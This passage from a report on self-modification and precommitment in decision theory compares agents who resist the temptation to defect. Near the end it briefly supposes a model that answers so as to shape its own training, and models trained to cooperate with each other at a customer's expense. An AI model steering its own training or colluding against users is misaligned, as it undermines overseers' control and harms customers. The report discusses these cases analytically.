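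One reply was that human beings can't modify themselves much. A second commenter answered that this didn't matter, because not doing something requires no modification. Others pointed out that it does require willpower. Some people can't give up smoking just by resolving to, and have to find a way of stopping their future selves from smoking, which is a change. The second commenter agreed about smokers, but not about people already predisposed not to negotiate in certain situations. Those people don't change by refusing to negotiate, but they would change if they negotiated because they had accepted a naive theory of rationality.

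The two sides were describing different people. If Ada has always kept her agreements, she changes nothing about herself by keeping this one, but she does have to change in some way if she has always chosen the higher payoff. The answer is less clear for someone who has never faced such a temptation. She may not know which kind of person she is until she acts, and her partner may not know either.

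Another comment in the exchange explains that someone who is already firm might still use a device because her partner has to believe that she is firm. Customers readily believe that a cashier can't lower a price, but they are less likely to believe an owner who swears never to haggle. Showing source code doesn't remove this difficulty, because the program shown may not be the one that runs.

### Changing one's goals on purpose

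Nate Soares, who later wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, once recommended deliberate self-modification to ordinary people. *Dark Arts of Rationality* (Soares, 2014) starts by imagining that a powerful being offers to achieve one of your goals if you agree to replace that goal with an easier one. Soares says you should accept, because the old goal will be achieved and you will have more time for your others.

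Soares thought people often face similar choices because they can't directly control their motivation. In his example, a young woman makes herself practise the sitar because she wants to be a rock star. She cuts corners, and her songs are trite. If she loved making music for its own sake, she would play in every spare hour, write better songs and be more likely to become famous. She should therefore try to make music a "terminal goal", by which Soares meant only something a person does without needing a further reason. He wrote that he had mostly refrained from changing his own terminal goals.

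Like MacIntosh, Soares argued for adopting new goals because doing so serves the old ones. But MacIntosh required a single consistent ranking, while Soares suggested that people could make use of inconsistency by treating a goal as an end in itself in one mental compartment and remembering in another that it was only a means.

Soares used compartments for beliefs as well. While studying, he told himself that his willpower did not run out, though he believed it did. If Ada copied this method, she might tell herself that Ben was certain to cooperate. She would then be setting aside the wrong doubt, because if she learned that the chance of his cooperating was only 0.2, she might cooperate anyway, with an expected payoff of 0.6, when defecting would give her 1.8.

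Soares later disowned the post. In a note at the top, he says that he wasn't skilled enough when he wrote it to take the good parts of these techniques and leave the bad, and that people can get all the benefits without compromising their beliefs. His stated reason has more to do with self-deception than with changing goals, and the sitar player doesn't have to believe anything false to love music.

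### Committing by deciding to

In Schmied's 2026 commitment theory, people commit themselves by making a decision rather than by taking a pill or using a mental trick. Schmied treats which choices are rational as a separate question from how people should commit their future selves to choices that will seem irrational. Everyone agrees that committing in advance to ignoring a blackmailer can be useful. Schmied concludes that people should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Schmied calls this the "great commitment" and invites readers to make it on the count of three.

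Someone who makes and keeps this commitment will act much like a follower of FDT, without having to believe that every act the commitment requires is rational. In this respect she is like the CDT agent that rewrites its own program, though that agent still defects against partners who judged it before the rewrite. Schmied thinks people can ignore this complication because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter.

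Schmied's evidence that such a commitment is possible is that people sometimes get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Their brains are physical systems, and what they think today can affect what they do tomorrow. Schmied describes the commitment as a psychological change, similar to becoming loyal to one's past self, and leaves open whether anyone could keep it when their life was at stake.

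Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected to giving up the word "rational". He did not want to accept that "we should force our future selves to be irrational" before ruling out a theory on which people always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two parts, one concerned with choices and one with commitments. Schmied also admitted preferring a view closer to Dai's, and had offered commitment theory mainly to make FDT's practical advice easier to accept.

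Dai's objection matters for Ada's reliability. If she thinks cooperating is rational, she can reconsider and still cooperate. But if she thinks it is irrational and has committed herself to it anyway, she will find a reason to stop each time she reconsiders.

Other readers doubted that they could commit themselves in this way. One wrote that part of his mind had started trying to make the commitment while another part was screaming that it would be stupid to do so without thinking it through. He added that reading a sentence would not be enough to make such a commitment, if it could be made at all. Another wrote a new ending for the story of the bomb. In it, the agent sees the bomb and wonders how strongly she ever made the commitment, and whether the predictor put the bomb there because it knew that she would falter. She then takes the safe box, as the predictor had predicted.

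People's success at getting up early is weak evidence against these doubts. Most people who set themselves a time to get up have done so before and have some habit of keeping to it, so their success doesn't show that a decision can create a habit, only that it can use an existing one.

### Four cooperators and one doubt

The following comparison is this report's own. Ben is good at reading people, and he cooperates first with anyone he expects to cooperate in return. This evening he has cooperated with four people, each of whom could now defect and get 5 instead of 3.

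- Nora never has this thought.
- Hal has the thought and leaves it alone, as he always has.
- Rosa used to follow such thoughts wherever they led. This morning, before she met Ben, she resolved to ignore them from now on.
- Dev took a pill this morning that makes him unable to have the thought.

All four cooperate and get 3. The table shows what has changed in each of them since yesterday.

| | Decision rule | Preferences | Options | Response to evidence about Ben |
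|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hal | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rosa | Changed, unless she already kept her resolutions | Same | Same | Same, if she ignores only thoughts about the extra 2 |
| Dev | Changed, because he can no longer compare 5 with 3 | Same | He can still defect, but not for the extra 2 | Depends on what else the pill removes |

Neither Nora nor Hal has changed anything, but Hal is more reliable because he already knows the payoffs. Someone could explain them to Nora in a sentence, and nobody knows what she would do then, so Ben can trust her only as long as nobody tells her.

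Rosa is the difficult case. Suppose she has always kept her resolutions, and followed tempting thoughts only because she had never resolved not to. Her old rule was something like "keep your resolutions, and otherwise take the higher payoff." This morning she made a new resolution for that rule to apply to, much as someone turns up a thermostat without rebuilding it. But if she has never kept a resolution, she needs a new rule before this resolution can have any effect. Liberman's objection to Holton suggests that she can't get one just by resolving harder. If nothing else in her has changed, she will probably take the 5, and Ben was wrong to trust her.

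Dev has changed the most, but he isn't necessarily bound. If the pill removes only the thought of the extra 2, he can still decide to defect against someone who is likely to cheat him. A cruder pill might remove all suspicion, and then anyone could exploit him. He would be bound in Schwarz's sense only if he had no decision left to make, which would be the case if he wore MacIntosh's exoskeleton.

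Whether any of them has modified themselves depends on what the term covers:

| Self-modification means | Nora | Hal | Rosa | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing anything in oneself that affects a later act | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing one's decision rule, preferences or capacities to alter a later act | No | No | Only if she needed a new rule | Yes |
| Changing oneself in a way that one can't undo by deciding to | No | No | No | Yes, if he has no antidote |
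| Changing one's preferences | No | No | No | No |

The first definition is too broad to be very useful. By that standard, people modify themselves whenever they form an intention or learn something that affects what they do. The word "precommitment" can be stretched in the same way. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter said that any cooperator is precommitted to cooperating. Someone replied that every property would then be a precommitment to having that property. The first commenter explained that he meant a property that stays fixed from when an agent signals it until the agent acts.

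The third definition captures what people usually find alarming about self-modification, but it excludes a programmer's change to her own code if she can easily reverse it. The rest of this report uses the second definition, under which the answer about Rosa depends on which of two kinds of person she is.

By the last definition, none of the four has modified themselves. All of them would still rather have 5 than 3, so MacIntosh would say that none of them cooperates rationally. He would say that a fifth person did if she came to want to cooperate with Ben more than she wanted the 5. She would also have changed more deeply than Rosa, who still wants what she wanted yesterday.

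If Hal trained himself ten years ago to leave such thoughts alone, he modified himself then, and he isn't modifying himself again by leaving them alone this evening. Similarly, an agent that installs an automatic way of skipping the question of whether to defect modifies itself by installing it, but not by using it later.

### When someone else makes the change

Hal's parents might have given him his habit, or a company might have trained the same habit into a model. If Ben responds only to what Hal is like now, he has no reason to care where the habit came from, so it works equally well whatever its source. But if someone else made the change, Hal has not modified himself.

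When researchers trained Kimi to defect against its copies, they used its own answers, so Kimi helped cause the change in its behavior. But it was choosing moves in a game, not trying to alter what it would do later, so this was not self-modification under the second definition. A model that gave certain answers because it wanted training to strengthen them would be a different case.

Training by someone else can also give an agent a disposition that it would not have chosen. A CDT agent that rewrites itself has no reason to become cooperative towards partners who have already judged it, but a trainer could make it cooperate with them too. However, Gauthier's argument that the agent had good reason to acquire the disposition may not apply, since the trainer may have acted for its own purposes. For example, a company might want two of its models to cooperate with each other at a customer's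 expense.

Training also separates whether an agent chose its disposition from whether it chooses its acts, two questions that are easy to confuse when people change themselves. A child doesn't choose to become honest, but an honest adult may still think about whether to tell the truth and decide to. Rosa's choice this morning doesn't make her act this evening any freer than Hal's.

### Reopening the choice to ignore a doubt

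If Rosa chose this morning to ignore the doubt, she can reconsider that choice this evening. The thought "If I defect, I get 5 instead of 3" then becomes "If I drop my resolution, I get 5 instead of 3." MacIntosh's argument about dispositions applies here too. She made the resolution because it would bring her Ben's cooperation. Now that she has his cooperation, the same kind of reasoning favours dropping the resolution. She could resolve not to reconsider, but she could reconsider that resolution too. The series ends only if at some point she doesn't take the thought any further, which is what Hal does at the start.

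Hal can review his habit safely if he picks the right time. Suppose he expects to deal with ten people like Ben, each of whom can see whether he still has the habit. He will get 30 in total with it and only 10 without it. If he reviews it just after the first person has cooperated, he still has good reason to keep it, because giving it up for good would gain him 2 in that deal and lose him 18 in the other nine. But if he asks whether to make a single exception that nobody will find out about, or if he is dealing with the tenth person, he will conclude that he should defect. A habit of never asking about single exceptions would prevent this in the first case, but in the second he would also have to not review the habit at the end.

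Dev can't reopen the question while the pill is working. Someone might offer him an antidote and explain that he would be 2 better off, but he couldn't follow the explanation. This makes him predictable but also prevents him from correcting mistakes. If Ben told each of them to take the 5 because he no longer needed the money, Rosa and Hal could reconsider for a good reason, while Dev might go on cooperating to no purpose.

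MacIntosh's agent can reconsider whether to cooperate at any time. She now wants to cooperate with people like Ben, so his having already cooperated gives her no reason to want anything else. She would change her mind if she learned that he would have cooperated whatever she was like. If Ada follows FDT, she can reconsider just as freely without having changed what she wants, but she too would defect if she discovered that Ben's choice had never depended on hers.
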